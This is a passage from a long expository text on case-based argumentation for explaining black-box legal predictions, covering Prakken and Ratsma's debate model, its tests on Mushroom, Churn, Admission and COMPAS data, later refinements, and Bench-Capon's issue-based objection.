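As in CATO, a difference does not count if it makes the focus case stronger for the side that won the precedent, so the bribery in Bribed is no reason to depart from Deceived.

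Precedents force an outcome exactly when at least one precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the focus case. This is Proposition 1 of the paper. It follows from the definitions because the first part of D(c, f) is empty when W(c) ⊆ W(f), and the second is empty when L(f) ⊆ L(c).

Prakken and Ratsma prove (Proposition 2) that if two precedents have opposite outcomes and each has some relevant differences from the focus case, neither precedent counts as closer to it. The relevant differences from a plaintiff's precedent are plaintiff factors that the focus case lacks or defendant factors that it has. For a defendant's precedent, they are plaintiff factors that the focus case has or defendant factors that it lacks. No factor can be in both sets, so neither set contains the other. An explanation therefore needs further arguments to choose between Deceived and NoMeasures.

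### The rules of the debate

The further arguments come from a game between a proponent, who defends the predicted outcome, and an opponent, who attacks it. The program plays both parts. The rules come from Phan Minh Dung's theory of abstract argumentation, which represents only which arguments attack which, not their content. In this theory, the grounded extension is the set built by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and so on until there are no more to add. An argument belongs to this set exactly when a proponent who starts with it can win however the opponent plays.

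The proponent opens by citing a precedent that has the predicted outcome and shares with the focus case at least one factor favouring that outcome. The precedent must also be a "best" one, meaning that no other precedent with the same outcome has only some of its relevant differences from the focus case. The opponent may reply with any attack on the citation. The proponent must then attack the opponent's last argument with an argument that it does not attack back. A player who cannot move loses. An explanation is a winning strategy for the proponent, which is a tree with an answer to every move the opponent could make.

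The table lists the moves, with the form each takes when the predictor expects the plaintiff to win Bribed.

| Move | Player | What it asserts | In Bribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Proponent | The same side won a similar case | Deceived |
| Missing pro factor | Opponent | The focus case lacks a factor that helped the earlier winner | No deception (F26p) |
| New con factor | Opponent | The focus case has an opposing factor that the earlier winner did not face | Reverse-engineerable product (F16d) |
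| Counterexample | Opponent | The other side won a similar case | NoMeasures |
| Substitution for a missing pro factor | Proponent | A new factor for the same side takes its place | Bribery (F2p) replaces deception |
| Cancellation of a missing pro factor | Proponent | An opposing factor is missing too, which makes up for the loss | The information is not obtainable elsewhere (no F24d) |
| Substitution for a new con factor | Proponent | The earlier winner overcame a similar factor | F16d replaces F24d |
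| Cancellation of a new con factor | Proponent | A new factor for the predicted winner outweighs it | Bribery outweighs F16d |
| Transformed precedent | Proponent | After the replies above, the cited precedent no longer differs from the focus case | Deceived, as edited below |

If several factors are missing or new, the proponent can combine a substitution for some with a cancellation for others. Two of these replies use an opposing factor that is in the precedent but not in the focus case, and CATO had no counterpart to them.

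Counterexamples are also easier to find than in CATO, where a counterexample had to share at least as many factors with the focus case as the cited precedent did. In this model, an opposing precedent attacks the citation unless the cited precedent's relevant differences are a proper subset of the opposing precedent's. By Proposition 2, this exception can arise only when the cited precedent has no relevant differences. NoMeasures and Deceived therefore attack each other, so the proponent cannot answer NoMeasures by citing Deceived again and needs the transformed precedent.

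Prakken and Ratsma call the model "top-level" because it does not specify which factors may replace or cancel others, so someone has to supply those definitions. CATO's factor hierarchy could provide the substitutions. Bribery and deception, for instance, could substitute for each other because both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. Cancellations could rest on the values behind the law. For example, a court that cares more about honesty than about stimulating competition has a reason to hold that bribery outweighs reverse-engineerability.

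### Defending a win for the plaintiff

In the debate over Bribed, the proponent cites Deceived. The opponent can raise either of the two relevant differences or cite NoMeasures. Prakken and Ratsma answer both distinctions by substitution. Each reply works as an edit to the precedent:

| Stage | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived as the court decided it | F6p, F26p | F10d, F24d |
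| Bribery replaces deception | F2p, F6p | F10d, F24d |
| Reverse-engineerable replaces obtainable elsewhere | F2p, F6p | F10d, F16d |

The last row has exactly the same factors as Bribed. If a court had decided such a case for the plaintiff, the result model would require the same outcome in Bribed. The proponent uses this transformed precedent against NoMeasures, and the opponent has no further move.

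However, no court has decided the case in the last row. The debate shows that the plaintiff should win Bribed if we assume that bribing an employee is as serious as deceiving the plaintiff, and that a product that can be reverse-engineered hurts a claim no more than information that can be obtained elsewhere. A lawyer can examine each assumption separately. The second looks fairly safe, since a competitor usually needs some effort to take a product apart but may need none to look the information up.

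The proponent could use the two cancellations instead. Deceived then loses F26p and F24d together and gains F2p and F16d together, which leads to the same last row. But this relies on different assumptions, which are harder to defend because they treat deception as offsetting the availability of the information, and bribery as offsetting reverse engineering. Bench-Capon complains that rebuttals of this kind make no sense in terms of trade secret law.

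### Defending a win for the defendant

If the predictor had expected the defendant to win, the proponent would cite NoMeasures, the only precedent that a defendant won. The opponent could object that the information in Bribed was not obtainable elsewhere (F24d is missing), that the plaintiff took security measures (F6p is new), and that the plaintiff won in Deceived. Prakken and Ratsma do not work out this example, but their definitions cover it.

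The proponent can answer the missing factor by using the earlier substitution in the opposite direction, arguing that competitors could get the information anyway because the product is reverse-engineerable. F16d is again the only new factor that could cancel the security measures, on the argument that locking up a formula achieves little if anyone can buy the product and analyse it.

| Stage | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
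|---|---|---|
| NoMeasures as the court decided it | F2p | F10d, F24d |
| Reverse-engineerable replaces obtainable elsewhere | F2p | F10d, F16d |
| Reverse-engineerable cancels security measures | F2p, F6p | F10d, F16d |

The result is Bribed again, this time with a win for the defendant. The proponent uses it to answer Deceived and wins the debate.

This defence is somewhat worse than the plaintiff's, because it relies on the same weakness twice. The definitions of the moves allow that, and a lawyer might well make the argument in court. The two debates also overlap. The plaintiff needs F16d to be no more damaging than F24d, and the defendant needs it to be no less damaging, so someone who considers them equally damaging grants both sides their first substitution. The two sides would then disagree about whether bribery is as bad as deception, and whether reverse-engineerability makes security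 measures worthless. A reader who saw both debates would find those questions quickly, but the method generates only the debate for the outcome the predictor chose.

### Why the proponent can always win

Bribed is an open case, so it is reasonable that both sides can defend a win. But both sides can also defend a win in cases that are not open. Proposition 4 states that the proponent has a winning strategy for any prediction, starting from any best precedent. It requires only that there is a precedent to cite and that the definitions always permit some reply to a distinction.

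The proof has three cases, depending on which outcomes the precedents force. If they force only the predicted outcome, the proponent cites a precedent with no relevant differences, and the opponent cannot reply. If they force both outcomes, the opponent can cite a counterexample, and the proponent answers it with the transformed precedent. If they do not force the predicted outcome, the opponent can also distinguish the citation, but the proponent can reply to each distinction.

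The proponent always has a reply because the set of factors that replaces or cancels a difference may be empty. With an empty set, the proponent asserts that the difference does not matter.

For example, suppose a defendant both bribed an employee and deceived the plaintiff. The plaintiff had taken security measures, and its only weakness is that it told outsiders the information. The case has F2p, F6p and F26p for the plaintiff and F10d for the defendant. Deceived forces a plaintiff win, because this plaintiff has every strength that the plaintiff in Deceived had and one weakness fewer. If a faulty predictor nevertheless expects the defendant to win, the proponent can still cite NoMeasures, which shares F10d. The opponent objects that the information in this case was not obtainable elsewhere, and that this plaintiff took security measures and was deceived. The proponent has no factors to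 offset these differences, because the focus case has no new factor for the defendant and NoMeasures has no plaintiff factor that the focus case lacks. The proponent therefore gives two empty replies, and still wins the debate.

Prakken and Ratsma admit that such a justification is weak, but argue that the user at least learns that accepting the prediction would make the case base inconsistent. This is useful because it means the predictor has contradicted a case in its own training data. But the user learns this only if the display shows that the replies were empty and that the opposite outcome was forced. A display that reported only the proponent's victory would be worthless, since the proponent wins whatever the prediction.

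An explanation is therefore valuable for the assumptions it contains. If the precedents force only the predicted outcome, the user needs to accept nothing beyond the precedents and the case description. If they force neither outcome, the edited precedent would force the prediction, by Proposition 6, so a user who accepts every edit must accept the prediction. The model does not measure how much a user must assume to accept a given set of edits. Replacing deception with bribery requires a much smaller assumption than ignoring deception altogether, but the model treats both as equally permissible moves.

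### Cases with degrees

Prakken and Ratsma also extend the model to dimensions, so that differences of degree count. They give the three example cases these values:

| | Deceived | NoMeasures | Bribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Plaintiff won | Defendant won | To be explained |
| Deception | Yes | No | No |
| Bribery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security measures | Entry by visitors restricted | Minimal | Access to premises controlled |
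| Outsiders told | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Obtainable elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverse-engineerable | No | No | Yes |

A precedent now forces its outcome only if the focus case is at least as favourable to the precedent's winner on every dimension. Bribed is weaker for the plaintiff than Deceived in three respects, because there was no deception, the product could be reverse-engineered, and the plaintiff controlled access to the premises, which is a weaker security measure than restricting visitors. It is stronger for the plaintiff in three others, because there was bribery, fewer outsiders knew the information, and the information was not available elsewhere.

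The debate becomes simpler because the opponent has a single distinguishing move, "worse", which lists every dimension on which the focus case is less favourable than the precedent. The proponent replies with "compensates", which lists some of the dimensions on which the focus case is more favourable. To transform the precedent, the program replaces its values on the listed dimensions with those of the focus case. Prakken and Ratsma call this "rather crude". Bribery plausibly makes up for the lack of deception, but the proponent can set bribery and the smaller number of outsiders against all three shortcomings at once, without showing which makes up for which. More specific definitions could restore such pairings.

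Degrees can also improve an argument. The plaintiff in Bribed told ten outsiders and the plaintiff in NoMeasures told only five, so a defendant who relies on NoMeasures can point to a second advantage and no longer has to count reverse-engineerability twice.

Prakken's first version treated factors and dimensions separately. He reasoned that the absence of bribery need not favour the defendant, whereas on a dimension any change in value that weakens one side's case strengthens the other's. The later version treats a factor as a dimension with two values, present and absent, so a factor can make up for an unfavourable value on another dimension, which the first version did not allow.

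Dimensions also complicate the choice between Horty's two theories. When Horty extended the reason model to dimensions, it became equivalent to the result model and could support only a fortiori reasoning. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) proposes a fix.

The extended model still assumes that increasing a dimension's value always favours the same outcome. It cannot represent a measurement like blood pressure, where high and low values both suggest disease but middle values do not. It also treats dimensions as independent, so it cannot express that a fact helps the plaintiff only when another fact is present, although a predictor may have learned such a combination. Prakken and Ratsma therefore leave open whether their method suits predictors that do more than add up the effects of separate features.

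### An earlier method without sides

Prakken and Ratsma took the idea of explaining an outcome by a winning strategy from a method that Čyras, Satoh and Toni analyse in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (2016). That method works out the outcome itself, and it does not record which side a feature favours. It starts from a default outcome. A past case attacks the default or another past case if it has the opposite outcome and all of its target's features plus at least one more. There is no attack if a third case with the attacker's outcome has all of the target's features and some, but not all, of the attacker's extra ones. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature it lacks. If the default survives these attacks, the new case gets the default outcome.

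In their example, Bob wants to rent out a room for £800 to £900 a month. The room is small and has its own bathroom, in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym. The default is that Bob's price is reasonable. A past case in which a small room rented outside that range attacks the default. A second case, in which a small room with its own bathroom rented within the range, attacks the first, so the default stands. This exchange is the explanation. Small rooms usually rent for less, but a private bathroom makes up for the size. If the case base also includes a case in which a small room with its own bathroom in an open-plan flat rented outside the range, the answer changes, because that case is now the nearest to Bob's.

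This works well when the past cases build on each other, as they do here, but the trade secret precedents don't build on each other. Both Deceived and NoMeasures contain F24d, which Bribed lacks, so Bribed attacks both. The default therefore always survives, and the outcome is whichever default the user chose.

Čyras and others later adapted the method to explain an outcome that is already given, and Prakken and Ratsma compare its explanation of a plaintiff win in Bribed with their own. If the default is a plaintiff win, NoMeasures attacks the default, and Bribed counters NoMeasures because the information in Bribed was not obtainable elsewhere. If the default is a defendant win, the explanation consists of Bribed alone. Neither explanation includes Deceived, the only precedent in the plaintiff's favour. Because its factors have no sides, the method cannot take into account that a past winner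 won despite an extra opposing factor, so it can omit a precedent that would support the prediction a fortiori. It also detects a conflict between two past cases only when their features are identical, so it would miss the conflict if a plaintiff with a stronger case lost after one with a weaker case had won.

On the other hand, the method of Čyras and colleagues can be used even when nobody knows which outcome a feature favours, unlike Prakken and Ratsma's. In the method's 2016 form, the exchange of attacks also determines the outcome, so the explanation is faithful in the way that IBP's was, an advantage that Prakken and Ratsma give up.

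### Assumptions in place of causes

A debate over Bribed depends on the training cases, the sides that the factors favour, the definitions of substitution and cancellation, and the predicted winner. Only the predicted winner comes from the predictor. Two predictors trained on the same cases that both predict that the plaintiff will win will therefore get the same explanation, even if one gave weight to the bribery and the other only to the security measures. Deleting the bribery and running each predictor again would reveal this difference.

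Prakken and Ratsma accept that their explanation "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". They aim only to show the assumptions under which the prediction would be justified. When the precedents do not force the predicted outcome, they do not conclude that the predictor is wrong, because the theory of precedent may also be wrong. The user decides whether to accept the assumptions.

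Prakken and Ratsma contrast their model with methods such as LIME, which explain a prediction by how much each feature contributed to it. A list of contributions is closer to an account of causes, but it does not compare the case with others. A debate over precedents can address why the plaintiff should win rather than the defendant. It is uncertain whether people prefer such an answer. Prakken and Ratsma cite an experiment by Binns and colleagues (2018), which suggests that explaining a decision by a past case may make it seem less just than other styles of explanation do. They suggest this may be because people understood those explanations better, which the experiment did not test.

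In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a more basic objection, arguing that when the stakes are high, people should build readable models instead of explaining closed ones. As Prakken and Ratsma present her argument, an explanation system is a second predictor, and it must be worse than the first, since otherwise nobody would need the first. It may therefore lead users away from correct predictions.

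Prakken and Ratsma reply that their system makes no predictions of its own. Proposition 4 guarantees an argument for whatever the predictor has predicted, so users are not distracted by a rival prediction. This answers the objection as they state it, but it also means that the system cannot warn users by disagreeing with the predictor. Any warning has to come from the content of the debate, such as an empty reply. The reply also does not address Rudin's main recommendation. If a readable model could predict the same cases about as well, a court would have little reason to use a closed one and then argue for its results. Prakken and Ratsma say only that researchers should develop and test both approaches.

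Prakken has since tried Rudin's approach as well. Peters and colleagues turned the debate into a predictor by running it for both outcomes and dropping the guarantee that the proponent wins. The proponent may now compensate for a shortcoming only with advantages that outweigh it under an explicit ranking, and can therefore lose. In some cases neither outcome can be defended successfully, and the program uses a default, such as the more common outcome. Peters and colleagues consider these failures useful because the user learns that the precedents do not support a decision either way.

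## Tests of the debate model on data, and its successors

Because the proponent can defend any prediction, the debate model helps a user only if debates over correct predictions look different from debates over wrong ones. Two invented precedents are too few to test this, so Prakken and Ratsma ran the model on three public datasets in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. The experiments test how the method behaves with thousands of cases, but since none of the datasets is about law, they don't show whether a lawyer would accept its reasons.

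### Mushrooms, customers and students

The Mushroom data describe hypothetical mushrooms, each either edible or possibly poisonous. Churn covers a telephone company's customers, some of whom cancelled their subscriptions, and Admission covers applicants to a master's programme. Prakken and Ratsma turned each row into a case and each feature into a dimension.

The model also has to be told which outcome each feature favours. In trade secret law, experts had worked this out, but here the researchers derived it from the data. They computed the Pearson correlation between each feature and the outcome, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If applicants with higher exam scores tended to get in, a higher score favours admission. For a feature with unordered values, such as a mushroom's colour, they computed a correlation for each value and ranked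 the values by it. This gives every feature one fixed direction, so the method can't record an interaction between features, such as if purple were a good sign only in large mushrooms.

Each case then served once as the focus case, with its true outcome as the prediction and all the other cases as possible precedents. The table gives the results for the full datasets.

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
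|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Features | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Consistent cases | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Trivial debates | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

A case is inconsistent if its outcome conflicts with that of another case under the a fortiori rule. Over half the Churn cases are inconsistent, which is unsurprising, since two customers with similar contracts may want different things. The conflicts come from a fairly small group of exceptional customers, and removing 798 cases (11%) would make the rest consistent.

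A debate is trivial if the proponent can cite a precedent with no relevant differences from the focus case, which leaves the opponent nothing to distinguish. Over 90% of cases therefore involve none of the substitutions and cancellations that make the debate over Bribed informative. This is partly because the case bases are large, and a larger case base is more likely to contain a precedent that forces the outcome. With random samples of 500 cases, 77% of debates were trivial for Mushroom and 62% for Churn. Trade secret collections are smaller still (IBP's had 185 cases), so contested debates should be more common there.

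A separate problem is that a case can have many best precedents. A user who asks why a mushroom counts as edible sees one of about 82 precedents that the model ranks as equally good, and nothing in the model explains why the user sees that one.

The proponent rarely needed the empty reply, which simply asserts that a difference does not matter. Among 1,500 focus cases, 500 from each dataset, only one needed an empty reply no matter which best precedent the proponent cited. This result is less encouraging than it looks. As van Woerkom (2025) points out in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis from Utrecht, the experiments let any advantage make up for any shortcoming. A non-empty reply therefore meant only that the focus case was better than the precedent in some respect, however minor.

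### Is an easy explanation a sign of a correct prediction?

A user might reasonably trust a prediction more when the opponent has no answer to it. To test whether that trust is justified, Prakken and Ratsma trained real predictors and compared the debates over their correct and incorrect predictions. They left out the Mushroom dataset because several predictors made no mistakes on it.

| Share of debates that were trivial | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
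|---|---|---|
| Admission | 95.1% | 68.8% |
| Churn, 500 cases | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| Churn, all cases | 96.9% | 93.5% |

What a user can infer also depends on how often the predictor is right. If it is right for 96% of Admission applicants, roughly what its test score suggests, then by Bayes' rule a trivial debate raises the chance that a prediction is correct only to 97%, while a contested debate lowers it to 79%. For this dataset, a trivial debate is therefore hardly any evidence that the prediction is correct, but a contested one is a good reason to check it.

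For the full Churn data, even the warning from a contested debate is weak. If the predictor is right for 80% of customers, the chance that a prediction is right is about 81% after a trivial debate and about 66% after a contested one. Fewer than 4% of cases produce a contested debate, and 93.5% of the wrong predictions produce a trivial one.

These wrong predictions are much easier to defend than arbitrary wrong answers. Prakken and Ratsma note that when every true outcome is reversed, the share of trivial debates equals the share of inconsistent cases, which is about 20% for Admission and 52% for full Churn. Among the predictor's own mistakes, the share of trivial debates was 69% and 94%. This is probably because the predictor and the debate rely on the same past cases. A customer who looks like a typical loyal customer but cancels will mislead the predictor, and the case base will contain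 many loyal customers with weaker profiles who force the same wrong answer.

Consistency was a more useful signal. On Churn, the predictor scored 0.89 for consistent cases and 0.72 for inconsistent ones (out of 1, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). About half the cases were inconsistent, so a notice that past cases conflict would help many more users than a contested debate, which is rare. Prakken and Ratsma suggest giving this notice and showing some cases with the opposite outcome even when the rules of the debate do not require it.

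### Choosing precedents and directions

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, trace part of the excess of best precedents to a detail in how they are defined. Suppose a predictor rates a 40-year-old with two earlier offences as likely to reoffend, and that youth and earlier offences both favour this outcome. The focus case is weaker on both counts than a first precedent, a 20-year-old with three offences, and stronger on both than a second, a 50-year-old with one offence. The second precedent is plainly better. If the 50-year-old instead had three offences and the 20-year-old four, the focus case would be weaker than the second precedent only on offences, but still weaker than the first on both counts. The original definition would nevertheless keep both precedents, because it compares their values as well as the dimensions on which they differ from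 the focus case. If the focus case is weaker than two precedents on the same dimension, and their values on it differ, neither precedent can displace the other.

Under the replacement definition by Van Woerkom and colleagues, the best precedent is the one with the fewest dimensions on which the focus case is weaker, and ties go to the precedent with the most values identical to those of the focus case. On the three datasets, this cut the average number of best precedents from 82, 76 and 106 to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. The choice is much less arbitrary for a program, but perhaps not for a lawyer, because a precedent that differs only in lacking deception would rank above one that differs in two minor respects. Van Woerkom and colleagues call the definition somewhat ad hoc.

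The thesis addresses a more basic weakness, the use of correlation to set directions. The correlation for a rare value stays close to zero even when that value is strongly associated with an outcome. In one dataset on reoffending, Asian defendants had the lowest reoffending rate of any racial group (28%), but they were so few that correlation ranked them a little over halfway. Van Woerkom therefore used logistic regression, which estimates the influence of all the features together. The next table compares the two methods. A landmark is a case whose outcome isn't forced by any other case in the case base. The Welfare data are simulated decisions about a benefit for people visiting a spouse in hospital.

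| Data | Cases | Consistent, by correlation | Consistent, by regression | Landmarks, by correlation | Landmarks, by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% | 23 | 23 |
| Churn | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% | 1,259 | 6,009 |
| Admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% | 41 | 90 |
| Welfare | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% | 634 | 462 |

(The correlation figure for Churn is eleven points above Prakken and Ratsma's. Van Woerkom attributes this to the removal of duplicates, but only 22 cases disappeared, too few to explain it.)

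Setting the directions by regression removes nearly all of Churn's inconsistency, but it also leaves few cases comparable, and cases that cannot be compared cannot contradict each other. With the new directions, 86% of Churn cases are landmarks, meaning that no other case forces their outcome. Debates over these cases would no longer be trivial, so Prakken and Ratsma's finding that over 90% of debates are trivial depends heavily on how they set the directions. High consistency is impressive only when a few landmarks force the outcomes of many cases, as in Mushroom, where 23 cases force the outcomes of all the others. For Welfare, regression made consistency worse, so neither method is reliable without someone who knows which direction each feature should have.

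### COMPAS as a case base

Van Woerkom also applied the theory to data much closer to a court's work. COMPAS is a commercial program, widely used in the United States, that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 Angwin and colleagues published data on thousands of people it had scored, including whether they reoffended within two years. Van Woerkom treated 5,873 of these people as precedents, with reoffending as the outcome.

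Only 8.1% of the cases were consistent, and using regression instead of correlation could not raise this figure because both gave the same directions. Only 88 cases were landmarks. Together, these figures mean that the precedents force both outcomes for at least nine people in ten. The program could defend "will reoffend" and "will not reoffend" with equally trivial debates, and a judge who saw only the debate for the predicted outcome would not know that one existed for the opposite outcome.

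The result damages this use of the theory of precedent more than the theory itself. A court that finds against a plaintiff with a stronger case than an earlier winner has contradicted an earlier decision and owes an explanation, but there is no such contradiction when one person reoffends and another with a worse record does not. In *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) ask whether COMPAS's own risk scores and recommended levels of supervision follow the a fortiori principle. This question is more suitable because a program can fairly be expected to treat a worse record no more leniently than a better one.

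These data are also difficult for other argument-based methods. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, extended the method of Čyras and colleagues, which assigns no sides to features. That method originally needed hand-written features that were either present or absent. Paulino-Passos and Toni took the features from a decision tree instead, so a split such as "at most three earlier offences" became a feature. When people with identical features had different outcomes, the most successful variant discarded the less common outcome before the debate began, so these contradictions do not appear in its explanations. This variant predicted reoffending correctly for 66% of people, compared with 67% for ordinary decision trees, and its models were about 91% smaller.

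### Precedents with more and less authority

Deleting contradictory cases also makes a case base consistent, but the explanation is then based on only the remaining cases. In *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2022) proposed keeping every case and preferring precedents that the rest of the case base supports. They developed the idea further in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (2023).

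To measure a precedent's authority, they look at all the cases, including the precedent itself, that are at least as strong for its winner as it was. Let a be the number of these with the same outcome, d the number with the opposite outcome, and N the size of the whole case base. Relative authority is a / (a + d), and absolute authority is a / N. Relative authority alone would give full marks to an isolated precedent that nothing supports or contradicts, so Peters and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean:

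authority = 2RA / (R + A),

where R is relative and A absolute authority. Suppose a case base of 200 contains ten cases at least as strong for the plaintiff as Deceived, and plaintiffs won nine of them. Deceived then has a relative authority of 0.9, an absolute authority of 0.045, and a combined authority of about 0.086. An isolated precedent in the same case base would get about 0.01.

They tested several versions on six datasets and counted how often a best precedent forced the wrong outcome. For 6,000 COMPAS cases the count fell from 492,176 to zero. For 6,000 decisions of the US Supreme Court, the only court decisions among the six datasets, it fell from 62,600 to 16, while the average number of best precedents rose from 29 to 44. The published definition does not explain these falls. It drops a precedent only if another has fewer relevant differences and at least as much authority. A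 precedent that forces an outcome has no relevant differences, so the definition never drops it. The program presumably applies a stricter condition.

Even if the count is right, the data still contain contradictions, and the user is no longer warned about them. Roughly one in six of the Supreme Court cases would have to be removed to make the rest consistent. Some of that conflict may reflect changes in the law, since the Court can overrule itself. Measuring authority by counting would then favour an old line of cases over the decision that overruled it.

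The 2023 paper also removes the need for access to the training data. Owners may withhold these data, and at the Dutch national police, where Peters works, privacy rules have prevented some staff from seeing the data even though they could use the predictor. Peters and colleagues build the case base from the predictor's own earlier predictions. They trained a predictor on half of the Churn data, had it predict the other half one case at a time, and added each prediction to the case base. The number of best precedents and the share of trivial debates stayed close to what the true outcomes would have given. There were fewer contradictions, because the predictor applied the general pattern even to customers who were exceptions to it.

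Peters and colleagues consider it an advantage that the debate now follows what the predictor has learned, including its mistakes. This makes the explanation somewhat more faithful, since two predictors that disagree will build up different case bases. But it makes the justification worse, because a program's past outputs lack the authority by which a court's past decisions can bind later courts, and a mistake the program makes often enough becomes well supported by precedent.

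### What may make up for what

In the thesis, Van Woerkom proves that the proponent can win from a given precedent exactly when the precedent forces the outcome or when the focus case's advantages compensate for its shortcomings under the definitions supplied. Opposing precedents never change who wins, because any reply that answers the distinctions also produces the transformed precedent that answers every counterexample. In the debate over Bribed, NoMeasures gives the reader a case to compare, but the result would be the same without it. When the precedent does not force the outcome, the winner therefore depends on how compensation is defined, which Prakken and Ratsma left open.

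*Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) fills this gap with a second layer of argument. Its example is a program that predicts whether an attack was terrorism. The attack involved a more sophisticated weapon than the precedent did, which counts against terrorism here, but it also killed more people. An expert may state that casualties outweigh the weapon if there were at least four. Another may add an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons, and a third may set that exception aside if at least thirty people died. The proponent may claim that the casualties compensate for the weapon only if the argument for this survives the objections. In Bribed, a lawyer could likewise argue that bribery makes up for the lack of deception only if the bribed employee knew the secret, which is a much better reason than merely asserting that one replaces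 the other.

Experts rarely have such rules ready, so Peters and colleagues also derive them from data. A program first learns if-then rules that predict the outcome. For the cases each rule covers, they then use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to find which features matter most to the original predictor. One group of features may compensate for another if it matters sufficiently more. They tried this on a database of terrorist incidents, predicting which were suicide attacks. Even though they limited the search to small groups of the most important features, the 56 learned rules allowed up to 115,192 preferences between groups, too many for any expert to review.

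In this version, the predictor's inner workings have some influence on the debate for the first time. The version also blurs the difference between the features that influenced the prediction and those that ought to count. If a predictor relies heavily on nationality, the procedure will rank nationality above other features and treat that ranking as knowledge of the field, and an expert could remove it only after noticing it.

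The predictor that Peters and colleagues built from the debate model in 2026 gets its preferences this way. On Churn it was right for 77% of customers, compared with 73% for a decision tree and 79% for a random forest, which combines many trees. On COMPAS it was right for 67% of cases, barely above the 66% from always predicting the more common outcome. The debate model allowed a defence of either outcome in 86% of the COMPAS cases, which fits van Woerkom's finding that the precedents there force almost any outcome.

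Where the debate supported only one outcome, the debate model did better, with 82% on Churn and 75% on COMPAS. The random forest also improved on these cases, to 82% and 71%, so one-sided debates partly just pick out the easier cases. Still, a program that tries to defend both outcomes, and reports when it can defend both, gives a more reliable warning than one that defends only the prediction.

Peters and colleagues also argue the debates are simpler than decision trees because they are never more than three moves deep. On COMPAS, however, the average debate had about 72 branches and the largest had 1,093. The decision tree had 1,993 endpoints, but to understand one prediction, a reader needs to follow only one path, which averages about fifteen steps.

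They describe one comparison on real administrative decisions, by Nouwens and others, who used over 30,000 Dutch medical assessments of fitness to drive. Ordinary retrieval of similar cases gave the best predictions, and a hybrid of similarity and precedent also beat the methods that relied on precedential constraint alone. A good measure of similarity can evidently predict the correct outcome when no precedent forces it, but a driver who loses her licence would still need to know why similarity to earlier cases should count against her.

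### Tests with people

All these results come from counting precedents, contradictions and correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma did not test whether people understood their explanations, though their mushroom example, which had 22 features, made them think that users would need fewer features. In 2026, Peters and colleagues still called for a systematic user study. They note that a reader may need to understand both the rules of the debate and the source of the preferences, and that nobody knows whether experts find this easier than a decision tree.

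Binns and colleagues did run an experiment with people, and found that citing a past case can make a decision seem less just. This finding need not count against such explanations. If a bank refuses someone a loan because a stranger with a similar income once defaulted, the applicant may have good reason to feel unjustly treated, and an explanation that hid the comparison would only make her more content. People might also respond differently to a debate than to a past case alone, since a debate addresses the differences between the two people. A more useful experiment would give lawyers a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions, each with its debate, and measure whether they reject more of the incorrect ones than lawyers who see only the predictions.

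## Bench-Capon's objection: factors settle issues, and issues settle the outcome

In the debate over Bribed, one argument is that competitors can reverse-engineer the product, and the plaintiff may reply that the defendant bribed an employee. A trade secrets lawyer would find this reply odd because the bribe, though wrong, has no bearing on whether the information was worth protecting. Bench-Capon raised this objection in 2021 and attributed the problem to the structure of the debate, in which factors count directly for or against the outcome. Courts instead use factors to decide particular legal issues, and those decisions determine who wins.

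### The argument

Bench-Capon makes the case mostly through examples. The argument behind them runs roughly as follows.

1. The law lists what a plaintiff must establish. Once a court has answered these issues, the outcome follows by rule.
2. A factor is a reason for answering an issue one way or the other, and courts weigh it only against other factors that bear on the same issue.
3. A win for the plaintiff is therefore right only if the plaintiff wins every issue that the rule requires, and a win for the defendant only if the plaintiff loses at least one of them.
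4. A list of factors for and against the outcome does not show who won each issue.
5. So such a list does not yet justify the decision.

Suppose a defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee (F2p), deceived the plaintiff (F26p) and tapped its phones (F22p), but the plaintiff had already presented its formula at a public conference (F27d). The plaintiff has three serious factors to the defendant's one, but still loses because the formula was no longer secret. Someone who weighs all four factors together might reach the right result, but would have to say that the presentation outweighed the bribery, deception and phone tapping. That reason is wrong because the presentation makes the other three factors irrelevant.

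### Three stages from facts to outcome

*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) divides a court's work after it has found the facts into three stages. *Mason*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case, illustrates all three.

- **Factor ascription** goes from facts to factors. Kamerzel, in *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a case brief, reports that Mason told only the bartenders the recipe, forbade them to pass it on and had them mix the drink out of the customers' sight. Someone has to judge whether this was enough for security measures (F6p).
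- **Issue resolution** goes from factors to issues. Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations (F1d), but the distillery knew that it was confidential (F21p). The court has to decide which matters more to the question of whether the distillery owed Mason confidence.
- **Outcome determination** goes from issues to the result. If the recipe was a trade secret and the distillery misappropriated it, Mason wins.

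The defendant's objections differ from stage to stage. A defendant can argue that the precautions were too weak to count, or that a precedent on confidence does not fit. At the last stage the rule is strict, so the defendant must deny that the plaintiff won an issue or show that the rule has an exception. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's example of an exception is an employee who developed the information alone (F3d).

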